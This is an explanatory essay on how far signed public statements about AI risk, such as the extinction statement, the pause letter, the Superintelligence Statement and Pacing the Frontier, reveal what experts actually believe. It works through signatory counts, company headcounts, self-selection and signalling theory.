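# What signed statements on AI risk show about expert opinion

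## Four AI risk statements and the inference drawn from them

Since 2023, researchers, company executives and public figures, sometimes thousands at a time, have signed short public statements about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). One says the world should act on the risk of extinction from AI. Another calls for a six-month pause in training the largest systems, another for a ban on a class of future systems, and the most recent for government help in preparing to slow development. Politicians, journalists and campaigners often cite the lists of signatories as evidence of what experts think.

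A signed statement of this kind is a public text to which individuals add their names. There is no record of who declined, which makes the list of signatories harder to interpret than a survey. A survey asks everyone in a group, or a sample of them, the same question and reports how many answered and what they said. A signed statement collects only the people who accept a given answer. The list could misrepresent expert opinion about a risk even if the risk is real.

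### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a 22-word statement. It says that reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. It contains no probability, no date, no account of how extinction would happen and no request to anyone in particular.

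*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), published in The New York Times the day the statement was released, reported more than 350 signers. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared a Turing Award for research on neural networks with Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, who had not signed.

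The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, told Roose that the sentence should unite people who disagreed about particular dangers or remedies, and that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. The organisers first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton. It then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed. Others could submit their names on the website, but the organisers published only the names of people whose standing met their threshold. They confirmed signers by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

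The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives two purposes. The organisers wanted to make it easier to speak about the most severe risks of advanced AI, which people can find difficult, and to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who take such risks seriously. Common knowledge is a technical term for a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows the others know, and so on. A public list can create it among researchers who worry in private and assume that their colleagues would laugh. Hendrycks complained to Roose of a misconception, even among AI researchers, that only "a handful of doomers" existed. To correct that misconception, a list needs to be longer than people expected, but it does not need to include most of the field, and the preamble does not claim that this one does.

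### The pause letter

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI, had issued an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The remaining signers "only found out about the letter when asked to sign", according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Once the letter was public, anyone could add a name through the website.

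The early list of signatories included Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Anthony Aguirre, a member of the institute's board, told Gorrell (*"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*) that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then appeared again, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. Readers of the discussion thread *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* also found entries for LeCun, who had not signed, and for Xi Jinping, with his country's name misspelt. The institute blamed malicious entries made after someone shared the embargoed letter too early. It stopped displaying new names until its checks could catch up, and said it had directly verified the names near the top of the list.

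These forgeries came to light because the names were famous. An invented lecturer at a real university would have attracted much less attention, so the forgeries that readers caught are little guide to how many they missed. The rules that the Future of Life Institute now publishes for its open letters address part of the problem. Every displayed signature must pass an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. The label "verified" also requires either direct contact with the signer or a public declaration by that person. An email check alone shows only that somebody controls an address, not that they are a professor.

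Counts of the letter's signatures vary by date and source. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 signatures on 31 March 2023. The institute's question-and-answer page, first published that day, mentions over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. The difference may be due to the backlog of unchecked names or to later edits to the page, which the institute said it would keep updating. By February 2026 the letter had 33,705 signatures.

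### The Superintelligence Statement

The Future of Life Institute also launched a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg Government covered it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The preamble again refers to common knowledge, this time about people "who oppose a rush to superintelligence".

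Anyone could sign, and the organisers advertised the breadth of the list. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch announcement, names Hinton, Bengio and Russell together with the political strategist Steve Bannon, two evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Prince Harry and the musician will.i.am. The institute's website now dates the announcement to March 2026.

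More than 2,000 people had signed when The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* covered the launch, and by that evening the Future of Life Institute was announcing more than 15,000. The statement's own page has since shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the group Ekō, while the institute's index of open letters has shown 134,015, presumably on a different date. Staff cannot contact that many people individually, so they ask signers through the website to judge whether other entries look genuine, and automated filters remove some of the fakes. A total this large mainly measures public support, and anyone interested in AI researchers' support has to pick their names out of the list by hand.

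### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, published a statement that only employees of such firms could sign. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. It adds that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it as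 companies.

The list had 1,134 entries on the first day. A copy that akrolsmir saved that evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) lists 867 named and 267 anonymous signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave a total of 1,324 on 2 August.

It is less clear how the organisers checked identity and employment. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) referred to "verified signatories", but the statement's front page describes no verification procedure. The organisers did know the legal name of at least one person whose name they did not print. An OpenAI employee who writes online as Roon, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, recalled signing with a real name and said that the organisers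 preferred the pseudonym. Outsiders cannot check the 267 anonymous entries, which make up almost a quarter of the list. Because only company staff could sign, however, one can estimate the number of possible signers from company headcounts, which is not possible for the other three statements.

### How a list becomes "experts say"

Politicians began citing the extinction statement within months. Von der Leyen (2023), President of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, introducing it with the words "Hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts warned us". Six weeks later the British Prime Minister, Sunak (2023), went slightly further in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, attributing it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts". He also said that there was a real debate and that some experts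 think a loss of control over AI will never happen. His case for acting anyway relied on the signers, because "so many of the biggest developers" were giving the warning themselves.

The organiser of the Superintelligence Statement generalised from its signatories to experts as a whole. In the launch announcement, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence and that "experts want to ban it". The institute had commissioned a national poll of the public, in which 5% favoured the current state of unregulated development, but for experts it had only the names of those who agreed with the statement.

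Some coverage of Pacing the Frontier misdescribed what the statement called for and how much agreement it showed. ABC7 San Francisco ran a CNN story under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), although the signers asked for the means to slow development and did not ask anyone to use them yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described "America's AI architects" as converging on a "chilling consensus". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, who said so many staff from rival firms had signed that there was "such strong consensus on this point". The signers agree with one another because only people who agreed with the statement signed it. Showing consensus across the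 industry would also require knowing the views of employees who did not sign.

### The inference in five premises

All of these uses rely on the same inference, that because many experts signed a statement, experts believe what it says. The inference depends on five premises.

1. The signers are experts on the question that the text addresses.
2. The signers represent the field, so that those who did not sign hold broadly similar views.
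3. A signature expresses a belief, and people do not sign merely to please a colleague, support an employer or join a cause.
4. The belief is the one the text states, and not some neighbouring belief that the wording also allows.
5. The names are separate judgements, so that several hundred of them carry much more information than a few.

A signed list can satisfy some of these premises and fail others. For example, every signer might be a sincere expert who read the text exactly as written, but they could all come from one small part of the field. The following sections test the premises on the four statements and then compare signed lists with surveys.

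Expertise is the easiest of the five to examine, because most lists give job titles. The Center for AI Safety sorts its signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Of the first fifty names on its page, 29 are in the first group and 21 are in the second, including a congressman, a constitutional lawyer and Altman. Von der Leyen and Sunak left out that distinction in their speeches. The Pacing the Frontier list includes chief scientists and research leads, but also a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta. The statement describes its signers only as employees of these companies, and it would be wrong to call some of them "AI experts".

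It is harder to decide which kinds of expertise are relevant. People who train large models know a good deal about what the models can do and how reliably anyone can control them. Ranking the danger beside pandemics and nuclear war requires knowledge of other fields, which is a reason to take the pandemic and nuclear specialists on the extinction list seriously even though they are not AI scientists. The Superintelligence Statement raises both a technical question, whether anyone can build such a system safely, and a political one, how much public support should come first. A machine-learning professor has no more authority on the political question than any other citizen. The premise about expertise therefore holds for a large part of the extinction list and for the technical content of the other texts, but not for the raw totals that headlines use.

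### Target population, self-selection and likelihood ratio

The remaining premises require three terms from statistics, which a shop petition can illustrate. Suppose a town of 10,000 adults plans to move its weekly market, and a baker on the current market square puts out a petition against the move. After a week it has 300 signatures.

The target population is the whole group whose opinion one wants to know. In the town, it is the 10,000 adults. For a statement on AI, it might be all published AI researchers or all technical staff at the leading companies. The choice matters because the same list of signatories can be a large share of one group and a tiny share of another.

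Self-selection means people decide whether to be counted, for reasons that may be linked to their views. The baker's customers are used to the market where it is. Residents who like the new site have nothing to sign, and people who shop elsewhere never see the sheet. Nobody can work out from the 300 names how many of the other 9,700 disagree, do not care or have not heard of the plan.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the claim is that most of the town objects, and the only alternative is that a fifth of it does. A fifth is still 2,000 people, more than enough to supply 300 signatures. If the chance of collecting at least 300 is 90% in the first case and 60% in the second, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Somebody who thought the two cases equally likely beforehand should raise their probability of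 a majority only from 50% to 60%.

Now suppose the question is whether a fifth of the town objects or only 400 people do. If only 400 object, three in four would have to find the sheet and sign it, and the chance of that might be 1%. The ratio is then 0.6 divided by 0.01, or 60, in favour of the larger number, and the same person should move from 50% to about 98%. The percentages are invented, but the same sheet is much stronger evidence that more than a few hundred people object than that most of the town does, for which it is weak evidence.

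## What share of the field signed

The baker's sheet has 300 names from a town of 10,000 adults, so 3% of them signed. The share who object to the move could be much larger, because objectors have to see the sheet and bother to sign it. For the same reasons, the number of experts who signed a statement on AI doesn't show what share of experts agree with it. The first day's list for Pacing the Frontier could have come from workforces where nearly everyone agrees with the statement or where few people do.

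### The signing equation

Four quantities determine the number of signers, k:

- N, the size of the target population
- r, the reach, meaning the share of that population who hear of the statement in time to sign it
- a, the share of the population who agree with the statement
- s, the share who sign among those who have heard of the statement and agree with it

Of the N people, N × r hear of the statement. If hearing of it has nothing to do with agreeing with it, then N × r × a people have heard of it and also agree. A share s of these people sign, which gives

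k = N × r × a × s.

Suppose 3,000 people in the town see the baker's sheet, 20% of them object to the move, and half of the objectors sign. The baker gets 3,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 300 signatures. If only 1,000 people see the sheet, but 60% of them object and half of the objectors sign, the baker gets 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 300 signatures. The number of signatures would be the same whether 20% or 60% of the town objected.

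Solving the equation for agreement gives a = k / (N × r × s). An outsider can count k and sometimes find N, but that still leaves one equation with three unknowns, r, a and s, which counting the names more carefully can't separate. To estimate a, one needs at least the sign-up rate, r × s, which is the share of all agreeing people whose names end up on the list. If the sign-up rate is 10%, there are ten people who agree for every signer, and if it is 50%, there are two.

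The equation depends on two assumptions. The first is that only people who agree sign. Some people may sign because a colleague or manager expects it, which the next section covers, and a few names may be forged. These signatures are easy to correct for if one knows what share of the total they make up. If a tenth of the signers do not agree, the correct value of a is nine tenths of the estimate, so an estimate of 40% should be 36%.

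For Pacing the Frontier, "agree" means supporting the request for pacing tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* distinguishes this request from a call for a stop or a pause, so even if *a* were close to 100%, that would not show that most staff wanted a slowdown.

The other assumption, that hearing of a statement has nothing to do with agreeing with it, is probably false for most statements. People forward a draft to friends who they think will like it, and the friends do the same. Suppose a fifth of a company's staff hear of a statement and 60% of them agree with it, while only 30% of the remaining four fifths would agree. Agreement across the company is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30%, or 36%. Even with the correct values of r and s, the equation would give 60%. It would underestimate agreement if an organiser mostly approached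 doubters, but that is unlikely when the aim is to collect signatures.

### Worst-case bounds

One can drop the second assumption, refuse to guess r and s, and ask what the list still establishes. If only people who agree sign, all k signers agree. Let q be the share of the non-signers who agree. Agreement in the whole population is then

a = k/N + (1 − k/N) × q.

The list of signers doesn't limit q, the share of non-signers who agree. The overall share who agree, a, can therefore be anywhere from k/N, if no non-signer agrees, to 1, if they all do. For the town, that range is 3% to 100%.

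The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach, called partial identification, since the late 1980s. He starts with the range of answers that the data allow under the weakest assumptions, then shows how far each further assumption narrows it, whereas statisticians often add assumptions until the data yield a single number. Readers can then see how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions. In a basic case, if 30% of the people in a survey do not reply, the lowest and highest possible shares who would say yes are 30 percentage points apart.

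Surveys of AI researchers have far more missing answers than that, as the later section on them describes, but they also record the people who say no, and each no lowers the upper bound. A signed statement records only the people who say yes, so the upper bound stays at 100% however many sign. The exceptions are the few people who refuse publicly, each of whom lowers the bound by 1/N.

The lower bound is more useful. It rises with every genuine signature, and calculating it doesn't require guessing how many people the statement reached or how willing they were to sign. If 3% of a company's staff have signed a statement, a claim that only 1% agree with it is false unless most of the signers were insincere or invented. The same list can't confirm or refute a claim that 90% agree.

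Organisers could narrow the bounds by recording whom they asked. Suppose they had written to 500 randomly chosen employees of a company and 200 had signed. At least 40% of those 500 would agree with the statement, and because they were chosen at random, the same would be true of the whole company to within a few percentage points. The views of the other 300 would still be unknown, but the lower bound would be ten times the 4% obtained by comparing Pacing the Frontier's signers with company headcounts.

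### Pacing the Frontier by company

Company headcounts give a rough estimate of how many people could have signed Pacing the Frontier. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count that the AI researcher Andrew Trask made on the evening of 28 July 2026, the day of publication. Trask searched the statement's web page for each company's name and divided the number of hits by the company's headcount on LinkedIn. The first four columns below give Trask's figures, and the last three apply the signing equation to them.

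| Company | Signers | LinkedIn headcount | Share who signed | Agreement if the sign-up rate is 10% | If 25% | If 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 98% | 39% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 33% | 13% | 7% |
| Google/DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| Together | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 42% | 17% | 8% |

About 4% of the staff of the three companies had signed. The share who agreed would be about 42% if one in ten of those who agreed had signed, and about 8% if half had. Without an assumption about how many of those who agreed had signed, the share could be anywhere from about 4% to 100%.

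The table shows that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed. Even if everyone there agreed with the statement, that means at least 9.8% of those who agreed signed it. If that rate was the same at all three companies, where 4.2% of staff signed overall, then at most 4.2 / 9.8, or about 43%, of their combined staff agreed. Anyone who reads the list as a sign that most staff at these companies agree therefore has to assume that people who agreed were more likely to sign at Anthropic than at the other two. The statement may well have spread that way, but the list doesn't show whether it did.

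There is some evidence that the sign-up rate on the first day was well below 100%. The list grew by 17% over the next five days, to the 1,324 names that Willison gave. Some staff may have changed their minds in that time, but most of the new signers had probably only just heard of the statement or got round to signing it. Even if all 1,324 signers worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, they would still be only 5% of the combined headcount.

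Some prominent people also seem to agree without having signed. Axios reported that Altman said, the day after publication, that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. A Google researcher, commenting on the website of *Pacing the Frontier*, counted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the leaders who have publicly supported the ability to slow down. Zvi's list of prominent signers includes neither man. These cases show that a missing name is weak evidence of disagreement. But a chief executive has unusual reasons to stay off a list of employees, so we can't tell from these two how common it is for less senior employees to agree without signing.

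### Problems with the headcounts

Trask quickly calculated the percentages from public web pages, and both the numerators and the denominators have errors. The errors in the numerators matter less. A text search counts a person twice if the company's name appears twice in their entry, as in "Google DeepMind, Google". Counts from the copy of *Pacing the Frontier* that akrolsmir saved the same day are slightly lower for all three companies, possibly because Trask counted a little later or because the search counted some people twice. With the lower counts, the combined share is 4.0% instead of 4.2%.

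LinkedIn headcounts depend on what people write in their profiles. Some former employees never update theirs, some contractors list the company as their employer, and some employees have no profile. Anthropic's LinkedIn headcount can be checked against the company's registration filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) cites the filing's headcount of about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. LinkedIn already showed 5,567 two months earlier, even though the company was growing fast. If Anthropic grew by the same number of people each month, it had about 4,900 employees in late July. If it grew by the same percentage each month, it had about 4,500. The share who signed would then be 11% or 12%. This correction raises the estimate of support, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about the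 sign-up rate.

The choice of which employees to count makes a larger difference. Counting all staff is right for a claim about what employees think, but most people who cite the list want to know what the researchers and engineers think, and the companies employ many people in other jobs. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed job openings and found that the share in sales and related work had risen within a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

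Salespeople probably make up a smaller share of existing staff than of job openings, because their share of openings used to be lower. Some of these jobs are also technical, such as helping customers to install AI systems. If 31% of Anthropic's staff and 28% of OpenAI's worked in sales, and none of them signed, the shares for everyone else would be 14% and 4.6%. These are upper limits, and the true figures are lower because several signers give sales as their job. Excluding recruiters, lawyers and office staff as well would raise the shares again, but the signers in those jobs would also have to be excluded. They include an associate general counsel at OpenAI and at least three people who work in recruiting. Nobody can do this accurately from the list, because many entries give no job title.

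The figure for Google is the least reliable of the three. Trask labels the row "Google / DeepMind", and Zvi takes the headcount of 10,219 to be that of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. But the signers come from all over Google, including the security chief for media customers at Google Cloud and software engineers who name no team. Many DeepMind employees appear simply under "Google", so one cannot separate the two groups.

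If half of the 199 work outside DeepMind, about 1% of DeepMind's staff signed, not 1.9%. If the population is all of Google, which employs well over 100,000 people, the share is below 0.2%. An analyst could defend using either population, as long as the numerator and the denominator cover the same people.

The combined 4% also leaves out the staff of Meta, which had 62 signers on the first day, and of xAI, which Zvi describes as the one company conspicuously missing from the list. A share of "frontier AI company employees" would have to include both. Because xAI had no signers, the worst-case bounds on the share of its staff who agree with the statement are 0% and 100%. They may disagree with it, not have heard of it or have thought it unwise to sign.

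### Senior staff

Zvi says the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff, and that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. The top of the list supports this, with the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, a younger AI company, as well as Anthropic's chief science officer. The lower bound on agreement is therefore much higher among the few people who direct research at these companies than among staff in general.

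Uneven recruitment makes the average harder to interpret. Suppose a company has 500 senior employees and 9,500 others, and half of each group agrees with a statement. The organisers reach 80% of the senior employees, and half of those who agree sign, which makes 100 signers (500 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). They reach 20% of the others, and a fifth of those who agree sign, which makes 190. This means 20% of the senior employees have signed, compared with 2% of the others. A reader might conclude that senior employees are far more worried, although the two groups hold the same views.

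The same numbers show how a sign-up rate from one group can mislead about another. Across the whole company, 50% agree and 2.9% signed. Among the senior staff who agree, 40% signed, and applying that rate to the whole company would put agreement at about 7%.

### Opinion or reach

Anthropic's share of signers is three times OpenAI's and five times Google's. By the signing equation, the ratio of two companies' shares is the ratio of their agreement multiplied by the ratio of their sign-up rates. Anthropic's higher share therefore doesn't by itself show that its employees are more worried, or even that they are more willing to see the pace of development controlled. Agreement is higher at Anthropic than at Google only if Anthropic's sign-up rate was less than five times Google's.

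If the whole gap came from opinion, the sign-up rate among staff who agree would be the same at each company. Since agreement at Anthropic cannot exceed 100%, at most a third of OpenAI's staff and a fifth of Google's could then agree. The three workforces could hold identical views if the whole gap came from reach and willingness to sign. Under the worst-case bounds, agreement could be anywhere from 10% to 100% at Anthropic and from 2% to 100% at Google, so the count is compatible with more agreement at Google than at Anthropic.

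There are good reasons to expect sign-up rates to differ between companies. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its founders signed, and the company announced its support and linked the statement to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. Its employees almost certainly heard about the statement and had little reason to fear that signing would annoy management. OpenAI also endorsed the statement, but it has more staff, and its chief executive is not among the prominent signers. Google is a huge company where many employees don't work on AI.

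A real difference in opinion is plausible too. Anthropic has presented itself as concerned with safety since its founding, and it probably attracts applicants who share that concern. The counts of signers provide only slightly more evidence of such a difference.

Timing offers a partial test. If staff at the other companies had only heard of the statement later, their numbers should have grown faster than Anthropic's as the news spread. Between akrolsmir's copy and Trask's count, Anthropic's number rose by 2% (13 names), OpenAI's by 6% (20 names) and Google's by 4% (8 names). That fits the explanation, but the increases are small enough that double hits in Trask's search could account for them. A count by company from a few weeks later would be a better test.

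The number of signers from one workforce can vary widely between statements. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found that six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed the Superintelligence Statement, but nobody from the leadership of any of the three had. Anthropic employed roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 and had grown since, so its six signers were less than 0.7% of its staff. Nine months later, Pacing the Frontier collected about ninety times as many names at Anthropic.

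Part of that difference must come from the texts. The earlier statement calls for a ban on what these companies say they are trying to build, while the later one calls for tools that nobody has to use yet. But the later statement's organisers also addressed these employees in particular, and the companies endorsed it. With so many differences between them, the two lists cannot show whether opinion moved between October 2025 and July 2026, or by how much. If only the Superintelligence Statement existed, an observer who mistook a count for a share of opinion would have concluded that almost nobody at Anthropic wanted any control on the pace of AI.

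### The letter to OpenAI's board

In one case, so many employees of an AI company signed a letter that the unknowns hardly mattered. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Within days, roughly 700 employees signed a letter to the board threatening to leave unless its members resigned and Altman returned. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* puts OpenAI's headcount at 770, up from 375 that February.

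About 91% of the staff had therefore signed. Since none of r, a and s can exceed 1, and their product was 0.91, each was at least 0.91. Nearly all the staff had heard of the letter and went along with it, and nearly all who went along with it signed. The worst-case bounds on agreement are 91% and 100%, compared with 3% and 100% for OpenAI's staff and Pacing the Frontier.

An error in the headcount matters much less here. A company that doubles in size within a year can easily have more employees than the latest published number, but even if OpenAI had 850 employees at the time, 82% of them signed.

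The conclusion now depends almost entirely on the assumption that everyone who signed agreed. As the next section discusses, people feel pressure to sign when most of their colleagues have. Even so, if a fifth of the signers did not mean it and none of the roughly 70 non-signers agreed, 73% of the staff would still have agreed. Agreement would fall below half only if more than 315 of the 700 signers had signed against their own view.

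### The extinction statement and its possible denominators

The extinction statement's organisers invited AI scientists and other notable people from any institution, so there is no obvious group to measure the signatories against. The share of AI experts who signed can be almost any number, depending on who counts as an expert.

Among the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the three companies that TIME called the most cutting-edge, the share who signed is 100%. Among the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for neural networks, it is two thirds, because LeCun did not sign. Both groups are tiny, and a writer who already knows who signed can always find a small group in which the share is high.

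The share is quite different among published researchers. For its 2023 survey of the field, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. The extinction statement had a little over 350 signers on the day of its release, so they would make up less than 2% of that group even if they all belonged to it, and many did not. Of the first fifty names on the Center for AI Safety's page, 29 are AI scientists. If that proportion holds for the whole list, about 200 signers were AI scientists, which is 1% of 20,000. The first names are the most famous, so the proportion further down may be higher or lower.

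A still wider group would include engineers in industry, doctoral students and people who publish elsewhere. If it had 100,000 members, even all 350 signers would be less than 0.4% of it. When nobody has counted a population, first names can sometimes substitute for a count. This method comes from the evolution campaign Project Steve and is explained in the section on rival petitions.

None of these small percentages is evidence against the statement. The organisers started with a few prominent researchers and published only the names of people who met their threshold of standing. The equation therefore needs another factor, p, for the share of willing signers whose names the organisers chose to print, which makes it k = N × r × a × s × p. A postdoctoral researcher who agreed with the statement, heard of it and submitted their name might still not appear.

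With such a procedure, r × s × p may have been very low for the 20,000 published researchers. The 200 or so AI scientists on the list would imply that half of the 20,000 agreed if the product was 2%, or that a tenth agreed if it was 10%. LeCun's refusal lowers the upper bound on agreement among the 20,000 from 100% to 99.995%.

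## What a signature costs and what it reveals

People sign statements because they agree with them, but also because a friend asked them to, because their manager has signed or because newspapers will print the list. The signing equation counts all of them as people who agree. A signature is weaker evidence of the signer's beliefs the more often people without those beliefs would also have signed.

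### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, doesn't commit the sender to anything and can't be checked by the listener. Signing a one-sentence statement is close to cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still carry information, but carries less as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

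Suppose the head of a company knows how dangerous a technology is on a scale from 0 to 10. A minister, who thinks every value equally likely, wants to match the response to the danger, but the company head wants a response one point stronger. If the minister believed exact figures, the company head would add a point, so the minister can't trust them. A cruder message can work, with "low" meaning anything below 3 and "high" anything above it. The minister then responds with the average of the range reported, which is 1.5 for "low" and 6.5 for "high". When the danger is exactly 3, the company head wants a response of 4, which is equally far from both. Below 3 the company head prefers the response to "low", and above 3 the response to "high", so the company head has no reason to lie. If the company head wanted a response 2.5 or more points too strong, the minister would learn nothing even from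 the cruder message.

Signing or not signing is a crude message of the same kind. In the example, "high" is honest, but the minister learns from it only that the danger is above 3, which is less than the word suggests.

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes how a cost can make a message more credible. Suppose a diploma raises a graduate's lifetime pay by $100,000 and teaches nothing useful. If earning it takes effort worth $60,000 to an able student and $120,000 to a less able one, only able students enrol, and employers can use the diploma to identify them. If it cost everyone $60,000, everyone would enrol, and if it cost everyone $120,000, nobody would. The diploma is informative because its cost differs between the two groups.

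The downsides of signing are usually about the same for believers and non-believers, since an angry manager cannot tell which of them meant it. Any difference in their willingness to sign must therefore come from what they gain. Both may enjoy the publicity, but only a believer also thinks that the warning might reduce a real danger. So a signature reveals belief when the downsides outweigh the publicity and goodwill, because non-believers would seldom sign in that case.

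### How far one signature should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks that 20% of a field's 1,000 researchers believe a certain warning about AI. If 30% of believers and 3% of non-believers would sign a statement of that warning, the list would have 60 believers and 24 non-believers. Believers are 10 times as likely to sign as non-believers (a likelihood ratio of 10), so a signature raises the probability that a particular researcher believes the warning from 20% to 60/84, or about 71%.

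Now suppose signing is more fashionable and 15% of non-believers would do it. The list still has 60 believers, but it now also has 120 non-believers. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a signature raises the probability that someone is a believer only to 60/180, or 33%. This list is more than twice as long as the other, but each name on it is much weaker evidence.

Not signing is weak evidence of scepticism in either case. In the first, 140 of the 916 researchers who don't sign are believers, so a missing name lowers the probability that a researcher is a believer only from 20% to about 15%. In the second, it lowers it to 17%. Because most believers don't sign, a reader who treats everyone missing from the list as a sceptic will misclassify most believers.

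Having more to lose by signing makes a signature better evidence of belief only if it deters non-believers more than believers. If the risk of losing one's job made both groups a tenth as likely to sign, the first list would shrink from 84 names to about 8, but 71% of the signers would still be believers. Nobody has measured how likely each group was to sign the statements on AI, so one has to judge this from what the signers stood to lose and gain.

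### What signers stand to lose and gain

Signing can hurt or help a researcher's reputation. A researcher who publicly takes extinction seriously risks ridicule in a field where many people regard such talk as science fiction. Hendrycks called the extinction statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The risk is greatest for the first few signers. Someone who signs below two Turing Award winners and three chief executives risks much less and joins distinguished company, so early signatures are better evidence of what the signers believe than late ones.

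Publicity goes mostly to signers who are already well known. A newspaper may name ten out of several hundred, and the others get little from the coverage. Access to policymakers is unequal too. A government that takes a warning seriously will want to consult the people who signed it. That access is valuable to a company whose products the government may regulate, and to a professor or nonprofit seeking money for safety research. The famous signers who make a list newsworthy therefore also have the most to gain from signing, whether or not they believe the statement.

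Obscure signers have a more ordinary reason to sign, which is to help a colleague who asks. Signing a short, reasonable text takes a minute and refusing may need an explanation, so people who mildly agree, or have no firm view, will often sign. This matters most when organisers recruit through personal contacts, as those of the extinction statement did at first.

For employees, much depends on how their employer will react. Letters by AI company staff differ a great deal in this respect.

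### Letters by employees

In June 2024, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind. They described risks ranging from misinformation to human extinction, and wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail.

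Signing this letter could be expensive. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that Altman had recently retreated from a policy that threatened the stock options of departing employees who did not cooperate. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company who signed openly.

The signers had an interest in the protections they asked for, but those protections are of little use to someone with no concerns to raise, and few such people would have risked a quarrel with OpenAI to get them. The letter is therefore good evidence of what 13 people believed, but very little evidence of what everyone else at the companies believed. Nanda and two other named signers, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, also appear on the Pacing the Frontier list two years later, when Saunders and Ziegler were at Anthropic.

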